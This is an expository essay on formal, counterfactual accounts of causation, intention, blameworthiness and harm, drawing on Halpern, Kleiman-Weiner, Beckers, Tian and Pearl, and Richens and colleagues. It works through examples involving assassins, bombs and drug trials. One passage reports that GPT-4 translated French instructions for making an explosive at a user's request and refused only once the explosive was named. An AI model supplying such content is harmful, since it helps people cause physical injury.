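In the model, an observer who is unsure what Hank values infers his values from his choice. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. In one of the settings, an agent who gives priority to loved ones values a brother as much as 30 strangers. To predict permissibility, the model gave a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved and lost.

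The fits are close, but the experiment mainly tested how people infer what someone wants. Killing the person on the ordinary side track never helps to save anyone on the main track, so the participants did not have to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge the loop case less permissible. The results also provide no evidence about reference sets.

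### Which clauses need counterfactuals

The definition of intending an action is interventional because it uses only EU(a) for each action separately and the fact that the agent did a. The second and third conditions for intending a particular result are also interventional, because they set the action or the outcome to a definite value in one hypothetical world at a time.

By contrast, the definition of intending to affect an outcome O uses a nested counterfactual, as the definition of cost does. The expected utility EU(a′, O as under a) combines the action a′ with the values O would have had under a in the same context. Intention can therefore depend on facts that no experiment reveals.

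Suppose a relief worker can go out to a village or stay at home. Two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, affect the results:

- If she goes, it costs her 1. The road to the village is certain to be open because she clears it, and supplies arrive if U₂ shows 1.
- If she stays, no supplies arrive, and the road is open only if U₁ shows 1.

Supplies and an open road are worth 10 together and nothing separately. Going is therefore worth 10 × 1/2 − 1 = 4, and staying is worth 0. In one model the two coins always match, and in the other they always differ.

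| What turns out as it would if she went | Staying, if the coins match | Staying, if the coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The road | 0 | 0 |
| The supplies | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If the coins match, the supplies alone are enough to make her stay at home, so she intends to affect the supplies but not the road. If the coins differ, both the supplies and the road are needed to make her stay, so she intends to affect both. She therefore intends to clear the road only if the coins differ.

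As in the earlier rescue example, no experiment on her action, the road or the supplies distinguishes the two models, because no single world depends on both coins.

The two verdicts still make sense. If the coins match, supplies arrive only on days when the road would have been open anyway, so clearing it never does any good. If they differ, supplies arrive only on days when the road would otherwise have been blocked, so clearing it is essential.

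We could make the definition interventional by letting the supplies arrive at random, with the right probability but independently of everything else. With only the supplies fixed this way, staying would be worth 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. That is less than 4, so she would intend to clear the road in both models, even the one where clearing it never helps. Removing the nested counterfactual from the cost of an action seemed to improve the definition in the earlier rescue example, but removing it from the definition of intention hides a real difference between her reasons in the two models.

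Her intention depends on what she believes about the coins. We could find out what she believes, though not whether it is true, by offering her a choice. Suppose a friend who can see U₂ offers to deliver the supplies on exactly the days when they would have arrived if she had gone. She will stay at home if she thinks the coins match, and still go if she thinks they differ.

As with cost, interventions are enough if the agent is certain what effect a would have on the outcomes in question, as in the cases of Louis's bomb, Daniel's programmes and both trolleys. They are also enough if utility is the sum of a separate term for each outcome and the outcomes don't affect one another. For example, if an open road and supplies were each worth 5 on their own, the relief worker would intend to affect both, whether or not the coins matched.

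The definition of intending a particular result includes intending to affect the variable, so it has the same dependence. Praise has it too, because agents get no praise for results they did not intend.

### Foreseen deaths

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to a standard legal example. A plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths are worth −50, and his alternative is a shopping trip worth 1. Planting the bomb is worth 50. If the payout were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it, so he intends the payout. If only the deaths were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth −49 and he would still plant the bomb, so he does not intend the deaths.

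This matches what lawyers call direct intent, but it would be a poor test for murder. English juries may find that a defendant intended death if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he realised this, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton adds it to the framework by choosing a threshold C, such as 0.99. A side effect of a is obliquely intended if its probability is above C, either under a or given that the agent gets the result he directly intends. The second condition covers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are still certain to die if the owner gets his payout.

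Both probabilities concern what happens under a single action, so this part of the definition is interventional. It also doesn't require the agent's utilities. But it includes too much, because it doesn't compare the action with the alternatives. The sun is almost certain to rise the day after the bombing, so under this definition the owner obliquely intends the sunrise. We could exclude such cases by also requiring δ to be positive for the side effect, which would keep the definition interventional.

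Ashton also objects that the original definition needs utilities for situations that may make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The objection is fair, but it applies less to this example, because the plane's owner can easily imagine getting the money without the explosion. It is harder to say how much an agent would value a man's death in a collision that never happened.

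### Intentions behind policies

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea behind intending to affect a variable but change the rule for deciding which particular result was intended. They consider an agent's whole policy, which specifies what it does given what it observes.

Their main example is a recommendation algorithm that shows a user addictive videos to keep her watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even higher utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's third definition counts only the best possible result as intended. So under this definition the algorithm intends her to fall asleep, which it cannot influence, but does not intend her to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose the videos.

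Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by fixing outcomes only in some causal settings. They look for a smallest set of outcomes, and a smallest set of settings for each outcome, such that fixing those outcomes in those settings would make another policy at least as good. This excludes settings where the user falls asleep, because the result there is the same under every policy. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model.

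However, looking for the smallest set of settings creates a new problem. Suppose a plant grows only if it is watered, watering has a utility of −1, and growth has a utility of 10. The week is warm with probability 0.95 and cold with probability 0.05. Watering has an expected utility of 9. If the plant were going to grow anyway in the warm week only, not watering would have an expected utility of 9.5. Since this is already better than watering, the smallest set contains only the warm week, and the gardener does not intentionally cause the plant to grow in the cold week. This conflicts with a requirement that Ward and colleagues take from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), that a result can be intended even if it is unlikely.

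Ward and colleagues assume that the background factors are independent, which excludes the relief worker's linked coins. But their definition still needs counterfactuals. Suppose an agent wants an outcome that has probability 0.7 under the policy it chooses and 0.4 under the only alternative. It can intentionally cause the outcome only in settings where its policy produces the outcome and the alternative would not have. As we saw earlier, the probability of those settings could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

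They also propose a test that requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or utilities. If the agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is made certain, it intended that outcome. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the far end of the level, other researchers had trained an agent that kept running to the end even when they put the coin in front of it. By this test, that agent did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so by the same test it did.

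Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, suggests the reverse, which is to block an effect and see whether people carry on. For example, to find out whether athletes train to win medals, we could ban a random half of them from competitions and see whether they train less. Knowing every effect of training would not answer this, because training leads to both fitness and medals, and either could be the aim.

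Both tests assume that we can change one outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent. Ward and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with the language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have shown GPT-4 what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

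## Whether the action caused the outcome

An agent can be to blame for risking a death that never happens, even though the agent can't have caused it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call causation purely retrospective, because it depends on what actually happened, and blameworthiness purely prospective, because it depends only on beliefs held before the action. To decide whether an action caused an outcome, they use the Halpern-Pearl definition, which extends a simpler test used in law.

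### The but-for test

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the notation used so far, doing a was a but-for cause of φ if the agent did a, φ happened, and [A←a′](not φ) is true in the same causal setting for some alternative a′.

The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would still have shattered. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it obviously broke the bottle.

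### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The Halpern-Pearl definition deals with backups by holding some facts fixed. Let X be one or more variables whose actual values are x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a causal setting if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in that setting.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that [X←x′, W←w](not φ) is true.
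- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC2 requires that changing X would have prevented φ if the variables in W had stayed as they actually were. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

For the bottle, let ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws, and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. Billy throws exactly when Suzy doesn't, so BT = 1 − ST, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. In the actual setting, Suzy throws and Billy doesn't. If we change ST to 0 but keep BT at its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't shatter. AC2 is met with W = {BT}, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the shattering.

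We may only hold variables at their actual values, which matters when two people act at once. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) takes an example from Braham and van Hees in which two assassins shoot and both bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. If we change only the first assassin's action, the victim still dies, because we can hold the second assassin's action only at its actual value, which is shooting. If we change both actions, the victim survives. The two shots together therefore meet AC2. Neither shot meets it alone, so the pair also meets AC3 and is an actual cause. Each shot is *part of* a cause, which is what matters for judging an individual.

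Suppose the first assassin is slightly faster, and the victim collapses before the second bullet arrives, so that it misses. With variables only for the two shots and the death, we still couldn't distinguish the assassins' roles, so we need to add variables for whether each bullet hits. If we then remove the first shot and hold fixed that the second bullet missed, the victim lives. The first shot is therefore a cause of the death, and the second is not even part of a cause.

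### Cases against the definition

Beckers argues that the definition sometimes counts too many things as causes, using a variant of an example from Halpern and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Clearly A did not cause the death, and the definition gives that result.

In Beckers's variant, C shoots only if B doesn't. A does the same thing as before, but loading B's gun is now part of a cause. If B had shot, C would not have, and the prisoner would have lived only if B's gun had been empty. So changing both "A loads" and "B doesn't shoot" prevents the death, while changing either alone does not. Loading the gun removed one way the prisoner might have survived, but it is hard to accept that it caused a death from C's bullet.

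If A was certain that B would shoot, then A expected the prisoner to die if A loaded the gun and to live otherwise, so δ = 1. The only remaining reason not to hold A responsible for the death is that A did not cause it, so wrongly judging A to be a cause would also mean wrongly holding A responsible.

Beckers also discusses a case from Rosenberg and Glymour in which the definition seems to leave out a cause. A gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Let D = 1 if the leader acts and X = 1 if a gang member shoots, with X = D. The victim dies if either is 1. Nobody would have shot without the leader's act, so that act is a cause by itself. The victim would still die if only the gang member's shot were changed, and AC3 rules out adding that shot to the leader's act. The gang member's shot is therefore not part of any cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour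 call "a morally intolerable result".

But this model uses one variable for both the leader's order and his own shot. If we separate them, the order leads to both shots, and either shot is enough to kill. Preventing the death without changing the order then requires removing both shots, as with the two assassins, so the gang member's shot is part of a cause. The example is a good reason to choose variables carefully, but the loader case is harder to answer by changing the variables.

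Beckers prefers a definition called counterfactual NESS, where NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Roughly, an event causes an outcome if it meets two conditions. First, it belongs to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome but would not do so without the event, or it is connected to the outcome by a chain of such steps. Second, some alternative to the event would not have led to the outcome by the same route. Under this definition, loading the gun is not a cause, because it could help guarantee the death only together with B's shot, and B did not shoot. Each assassin's simultaneous shot is a cause, because it was enough to kill by itself.

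Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a different counterfactual definition of causation could replace theirs without affecting the rest of their framework. They are right, because their definitions of blameworthiness and intention don't refer to actual causes.

### How hard the calculations are

Causation is also harder to compute than blameworthiness or intention. To calculate δ, we solve the equations once for each action in each causal setting, so the time needed to compute the degree of blameworthiness grows only polynomially with the number of settings and actions. The same is true of checking whether an agent intended an action.

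To check whether an action is part of a cause, we may have to search for other variables to change with it and a set W to hold fixed, then confirm that no smaller change would do. With 20 variables, there are over a million choices of W alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems widely believed to be harder than the NP-complete ones. They conjecture that the same is true of deciding whether an agent intended an outcome, though this problem becomes manageable if only a few outcomes affect the agent's utility.

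The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the number of settings can be enormous. With 30 independent two-valued background factors, an epistemic state may contain over a billion settings, while causation concerns only the one that occurred.

### Why causation needs counterfactuals

AC1 concerns what happened in a particular context, and AC2 concerns what would have happened in that context if something had been different. Because together they relate the actual world to a counterfactual one, whether the action caused the outcome can depend on facts that no experiment reveals.

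In the two-button machine example, if the agent presses button 1 and the victim dies, her choice is a but-for cause of his death in model 2, and hence an actual cause, because the other button would have saved him, but it is not a cause in model 1. No experiment on the buttons can distinguish the two models.

We can tell whether an action was decisive if we can recreate the context. For example, someone who can restart a deterministic computer simulation from the same state can change one action and see whether the outcome changes. With people, we can usually only estimate how likely it is that an action was decisive.

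### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. This is the probability that the action was a but-for cause of the outcome.

Suppose again that the outcome has probability 0.7 under a and 0.4 under a′, and that the agents' choices are independent of the background factors. Of 100 people who do a, 70 suffer the outcome. We saw earlier that between 30 and 60 of the 100 suffer it only because they did a. The probability of necessity is therefore between 30/70 and 60/70, or about 0.43 to 0.86. If a never prevents the outcome, the probability of necessity is exactly 30/70.

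A court that asks whether the action was more likely than not decisive needs to know whether the probability of necessity is above 0.5, which experiments alone can't determine in this example. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked instead whether the outcome is more than twice as likely with the action as without it. If it is, the probability of necessity must be above 0.5. But a court can't safely reject a claim just because the ratio is lower. In this example the outcome is only 1.75 times as likely with the action, yet the probability of necessity could be 0.86.

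Experiments can sometimes also show that the action probably wasn't necessary for the outcome. If the outcome has probability 0.8 under a and 0.7 under a′, at most 30 of every 80 people who suffer it under a would have escaped it under a′, so the probability of necessity is at most 0.375.

We can learn even less from trial results if people's choices are related to their background factors, because the people who chose a may be unlike those in the trial. In general, we then can't put any limits on the probability of necessity from the trial figures alone. Combining them with records of what people chose can help a great deal, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit. Mr A chose to take a drug and died, and his family's lawyers blame the manufacturer. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people.

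| Source of data | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points out that the drug barely raised the death rate in the trial. Of the 2,000 people who chose for themselves, half took the drug. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. Among the 1,000 who did not take it, 28 died, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have been decisive in both deaths among its users. The probability of necessity is 1, though δ for taking the drug is only 0.002.

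Medical law may not always require such a calculation. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, suggest that American courts hold a doctor liable only if it was certain, given what could be known about the patient, that the treatment would lead to the bad outcome and that withholding it would not. If so, interventional facts are enough, even though the courts use counterfactual language, but only because the standard is certainty. Under the "more probable than not" standard that Tian and Pearl describe, a court still has to estimate the probability of necessity.

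The probability of necessity can also miss actual causes. If we know that Billy was waiting, it is 0 for Suzy's throw, although her throw broke the bottle. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their measures are too crude for cases with several stages, where we need to know how the outcome came about.

### What hindsight would do to avoidability

Updating the epistemic state on what happened would turn δ into the probability of necessity. The only settings left would be those where the agent did a and φ happened, so Pr([A←a]φ) would be 1. δ would then be 1 minus the probability that φ would have happened even if the agent had acted differently, which is the probability that φ depended on the agent doing a.

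In the example with 0.7 and 0.4, this would change δ from 0.3, which a trial can estimate, to an unknown value between 0.43 and 0.86. It could also make people blameworthy for choosing well. Suppose a doctor gives a drug with a 10% risk of death instead of one with a 40% risk, and the patient dies. Before the event, δ is 0. Afterwards, the probability that the other drug would have saved this patient could be anything from 0 to 1. Even if it is high, the doctor made the better choice and was unlucky.

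### When the outcome depends on pure chance

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about what would have happened under a′. Beckers's 2025 proposal for worlds with real chance gives an answer without that assumption. It treats the outcomes under different actions as independent when the model leaves nothing out, so the probability of necessity is the probability of avoiding the outcome under a′. In the example with 0.7 and 0.4, this is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so a court would find that the action was more likely than not decisive.

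Beckers proves that this agrees with a proposal that Galhotra and Halpern made in 2024. But the figure of 0.6 depends on the assumption that the model leaves nothing out. In a drug trial, patients differ in many unrecorded ways, and some of these differences probably affect how they would do under both treatments, so the range of 0.43 to 0.86 is a better answer there. The rule is better suited to a machine whose workings we know completely.

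It also quantifies the doctor's bad luck. If the 10% and 40% risks are pure chance, the probability that the other drug would have saved the patient is 0.6. A court that asked only whether the other drug would more likely than not have saved the patient would say yes, even though the doctor chose the safer drug.

Beckers describes the probability of necessity as entirely unbounded without the rule, and gives two models with the same interventional probabilities, one in which it is 1 and one in which it is 0. His claim holds for the two buttons, but not in general. The probability of necessity is unbounded only if the outcome is no more likely under a than under a′ and the two probabilities add up to no more than 1. Probabilities of 0.7 under a and 0.4 under a′ meet neither condition.

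### The older degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the expected value of their degree of responsibility. An action has partial responsibility if the outcome would have depended on it only after some other changes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a vote among 11 people. If the result is 6–5, each of the six in the majority could have changed it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6.

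Suppose a voter thinks that a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote are equally likely if she votes with the majority. Her degree of blame for the outcome is (1 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.58. Her δ is 0.5, because switching her vote would change the outcome only in the 6–5 case. If she is certain that the vote will be 11–0, her degree of blame is 1/6 but her δ is 0.

The degree of blame therefore takes into account a person's part in an outcome that no single person could have prevented, while δ measures only the difference one person could expect to make. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that the degree of blame, the older measure, ignores utility, so the cost of acting otherwise cannot reduce it.

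### Should decisions depend on counterfactual harm?

Courts use counterfactuals to assess harm that has already happened, and some researchers think people and machines should also use them when deciding what to do. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which it leaves a person worse off than some default action would have. Cases where it leaves the person better off count as benefit and do not cancel the harm.

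They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Lives either way | 50 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
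| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, so δ for a death is 0 whichever one the doctor gives. But the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, and Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

We don't always need counterfactuals to tell such treatments apart. If doctors can see whether a patient died from the drug or from the disease, a trial will show that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and treatment 1 kills none. For the outcome "the drug kills the patient", δ is 0.2 for giving treatment 2 instead of treatment 1. This is larger than the expected harm because it includes the 10 patients whom the disease would have killed if the drug hadn't. For them, the disease is the backup cause, like Billy with his rock.

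Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about decision-makers that score each choice using only the context, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions on what people care about, some change in how outcomes come about would always make such a decision-maker choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would have done at least as much good on average with less harm. Retraining on data from the new situation does not help if the scoring rule stays the same.

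For example, we could try to protect patients by scoring deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1. Suppose circumstances then change so that treatment 2 kills only people who would have died anyway, while treatment 1 kills some who would have lived. If both still save 80% of patients, the scoring rule will favor treatment 1, even though it is now more harmful.

The proof shows that such rules can't reliably track harm, but it doesn't show how anyone could detect that the harm had changed. If doctors saw only who lived and who died, trials of the two treatments would give the same results as before. Richens and colleagues accept that data alone do not determine harm, and suggest using upper limits on it when the causal model is unknown.

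They also apply their definition to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model learned from trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not test.

Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it has lower expected utility than withholding it, given what we know about the patient. They point out that giving extra weight to counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment saves 75% of patients and never kills anyone who would have lived. Someone who subtracts one extra unit for each unit of harm would score it at 0.75 and treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and so would choose the third treatment.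 Five more patients in every 100 would then die than under treatment 2. Nobody could later check whether this was worthwhile, because no patient would know which row of the table they belonged to.

Mueller and Pearl objected that looking only at experimental results can hide harm. In their example, a treatment reduces men's risk of death by 28 percentage points overall, but combining the trial with records of men's own choices shows that 21% of men would die with the treatment and live without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the same data show the harm without counterfactuals, because the treatment reduces the risk by 70 points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. They proved that, given the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether the data show that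 a treatment harms anyone.

This is a strong answer for doctors choosing treatments, because it also identifies patients they shouldn't treat. It helps the court less. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, both approaches detect harm, but the court wants to know how likely it is that the action harmed one particular person. The proof is also about what data can show, and in model 2 of the two-button machine, each button kills people whom the other would have saved, but neither approach can detect this harm from trials of the buttons.

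Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that comparing treatments by how many people they harm can lead in a circle. They imagine three options for tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1: death (1/6) | 4: latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | 5: cure with side effects (1/2) |
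| Weak antibiotics | 3: multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | 6: cure without side effects (1/6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But no treatment leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics would. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Ranking the options by expected utility never produces such a cycle, though the order depends on the utilities.

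In the example, only the number of patients who gain or lose matters, not how much they gain or lose, so avoiding death counts no more than avoiding side effects. The standard of comparison also changes at each step. Richens and colleagues weigh the size of each loss and compare every treatment with the same default. This gives each treatment a single score, so their ranking can't go in a circle, although a different default could change the order.

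## From the three parts to moral responsibility

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no formula that combines causation, blameworthiness and intention into a single judgement of moral responsibility. They note in a footnote that the psychologist Bernard Weiner uses "responsibility" for roughly what they call blameworthiness, and "blame" for roughly blameworthiness together with intention.

The three parts are hard to combine because people can seem responsible when any one of them is missing:

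| Case | Caused a death? | Blameworthiness for a death | Intended a death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drunk driver hits a pedestrian | Yes | 0.02 | No |
| A poisoner's victim survives | No | High | Yes |
| A poisoner kills someone who was certain to die anyway | Yes | 0 | Yes |

If we counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and multiplied the three parts, all three people would score 0. If we added the parts instead, a careful driver who could not have avoided killing a pedestrian would score about 1, for causation alone, while a drunk driver who got home safely would score only 0.02.

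Later work sometimes refers to "HK responsibility", but that definition comes from Beckers, who says that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not explicitly define moral responsibility and describes the definition as closely inspired by them. It holds an agent responsible for an outcome if two conditions are true:

- The action was an actual cause of the outcome under the Halpern-Pearl definition, or part of one.
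- By the agent's beliefs, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, so δ is above 0.

This leaves out cost and intention, so an objection to it isn't necessarily an objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Beckers also holds that people can be to blame for an outcome only if they are responsible for it, which requires that they caused it. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness can be high for an outcome that never happens.

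### Before and after the action

The parts are also hard to combine because causation is backward-looking, while blameworthiness is forward-looking. Intending a result is also forward-looking, but intending an action is backward-looking because it requires that the agent actually performed the action. An autonomous system that is still deciding what to do can use only the forward-looking parts, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to focus on blameworthiness in particular.

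We could make causation forward-looking by asking how likely an action is to cause the outcome. Beckers interprets Braham and van Hees this way, as requiring agents to minimise their chance of *causing* the outcome, whereas δ concerns the chance that the outcome happens at all. These chances can differ when something else might cause the same outcome.

### Jones and his backup

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. Black also wanted Smith dead and was watching. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

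The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, just as Suzy's throw was of the bottle's shattering when Billy stood ready. But δ for the poisoning depends on how reliable Black's plan was. If the plan had a 0.9 chance of working, Smith would probably have died anyway, and δ is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the plan was certain to work, δ is 0.

These figures assume an epistemic state that includes Black's plan. In many versions of the story, Jones has never heard of Black, so δ is 1 according to his own beliefs, and Beckers counts the second condition of "HK responsibility" as true. The troubling result arises only if Jones knows about the plan or if we judge him by facts he didn't know.

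Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intends to kill Smith even when the backup is certain. If Jones knows about the backup, their definition supports this only when he has some reason to prefer poison. Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones and having to shoot Smith is worth -1. Then poisoning is worth 10 and waiting for Black is worth 9. Waiting would be as good as poisoning only if Smith were going to die and Jones were not going to have to shoot him, so Jones intends to affect both the death and the shooting. But if he doesn't mind shooting Smith, waiting is already as good as poisoning, and by the definition he doesn't intend to affect the death.

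Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend assigning zero blameworthiness with another example. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will install Smith if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for the result. They add that nobody could really be certain of this, and that Jones's blameworthiness rises as the army's chance of success falls.

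The point about certainty doesn't help much. If the backup has a 0.99 chance of working, Jones, the poisoner, gets a δ of 0.01, which seems hardly better than 0 for a deliberate killing. The defence must then be that a number near zero correctly measures how much difference Jones expected to make to whether Smith died. That is easier to accept for a voter, who has done nothing wrong by voting, than for a poisoner.

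We can also describe the outcome more narrowly, as "Smith dies of poison". Then δ is 1 however reliable Black is, because Smith would not have been poisoned if Jones had held back. This explains why Jones seems blameworthy, but it requires us to decide that the manner of death matters as well as the death.

### The firing squad

Beckers finds it unacceptable that if each of two assassins is certain the other will shoot, δ is 0 for both and nobody is responsible for the victim's death. For a more realistic example of such certainty, Beckers suggests a highly trained firing squad of ten. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also concluded, in a case where someone chooses to cause an outcome while knowing it will happen whatever they do, that the person is responsible for it.

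A little doubt about whether the others will hit changes who is responsible under the yes-or-no definition, but it barely changes the degree of blameworthiness. Suppose each of the ten soldiers thinks the other nine each have an independent 10% chance of missing. A soldier who held fire would save the victim only if all nine others missed, which has a probability of one in a billion. Because this probability is above 0, every soldier whose shot is part of a cause is now responsible under "HK responsibility". But each soldier's degree of blameworthiness for the death is at most one in a billion.

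### A bomb with two switches

Beckers shows why we should not replace δ with the chance of causing the outcome, even though the firing squad example might seem to support doing so. The counterexample is a bomb with two switches and three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on.

An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. The colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

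| Switch 2 (the assassin's) | Switch 1 | Probability, given the assassin's choice | Working detonators | Did the assassin's choice cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.6 | Third | No |
| On | Off | 0.4 | Second | Yes |
| Off | On | 0.6 | First and third | Yes |
| Off | Off | 0.4 | None | No explosion |

By turning on his switch, the assassin raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowered his chance of causing one from 0.6 to 0.4. If his only duty were to minimise his chance of causing the explosion, he would have done the right thing. But he is clearly responsible, and δ, which is 0.4, gives the better answer here.

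In the third row, leaving switch 2 off counts as causing the explosion, even though the explosion would have happened anyway. This is because leaving it off keeps the first detonator working, and that detonator is enough to set off the bomb. Beckers checks that the Halpern-Pearl definition and two versions of the NESS test all give the same answers in this table.

### Beckers's combined condition

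Beckers concludes that the chance of the outcome should come first and the chance of causing it second. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the action caused it, under Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, and at least one of these clauses is true of some alternative, by the agent's beliefs:

1. The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but the agent would have been less likely to cause it.

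The assassin with the bomb is responsible under the first clause. In the firing squad, if the soldier had held fire, the probability of death would have been the same, but the soldier would have had no chance of causing it, so the second clause applies.

The second clause requires the outcome to be exactly as likely under the alternative, which can lead to odd results. Suppose a gunman has a 99% chance of killing his target and knows that if he refuses, a colleague who never misses will take his place. By shooting, he makes the death slightly less likely, so neither clause applies. He is therefore not responsible for the death if he kills the target, but he would have been if he were a perfect shot. It is hard to see why a 1% chance of missing should matter so much when he was trying to kill, though some people might accept the result because his refusal would have made matters worse for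 the target.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anyone who is not responsible. For everyone else, we take the actions that make the outcome least likely and choose from them an action a″ that is least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility for doing a is then

Pr([A←a]φ) − Pr([A←a″]φ) + α × max(0, Pr(a would cause φ) − Pr(a″ would cause φ)).

The first difference is δ relative to a″. The number α sets how much weight to give to the chance of causing the outcome. With α = 0.5, the earlier cases come out as follows:

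| Case | Rise in the chance of the outcome | Rise in the chance of causing it | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assassin turns on switch 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jones knows of a backup with a 0.9 chance of working | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Jones knows of a backup that is certain to work | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jones knows of no backup | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Jones now has substantial responsibility even when the backup is certain. But the degree can exceed 1, so it isn't on the same scale as the degree of blameworthiness, and it isn't reduced for cost. The ranking of the cases also depends on α. If α is above 0.4, Jones with a certain backup is more responsible than the assassin, who made an explosion much more likely.

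Beckers supports this measure with a finding by Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) about how people judge typical and unusual behaviour. Suppose one assassin shoots on 95% of occasions and another on 5%, each knows how often the other shoots, and this time both shoot at once. If either shot is enough to kill, δ is 0.95 for the reliable assassin, who expected to be shooting alone, and 0.05 for the unreliable one. If the victim dies only when both shoot, the two values swap. People's judgements follow the same pattern, as they hold the typical agent more responsible in the first kind of case and the unusual agent more responsible in the second. δ alone also predicts this pattern, so the finding doesn't show that we need the second term.

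### What the second clause costs

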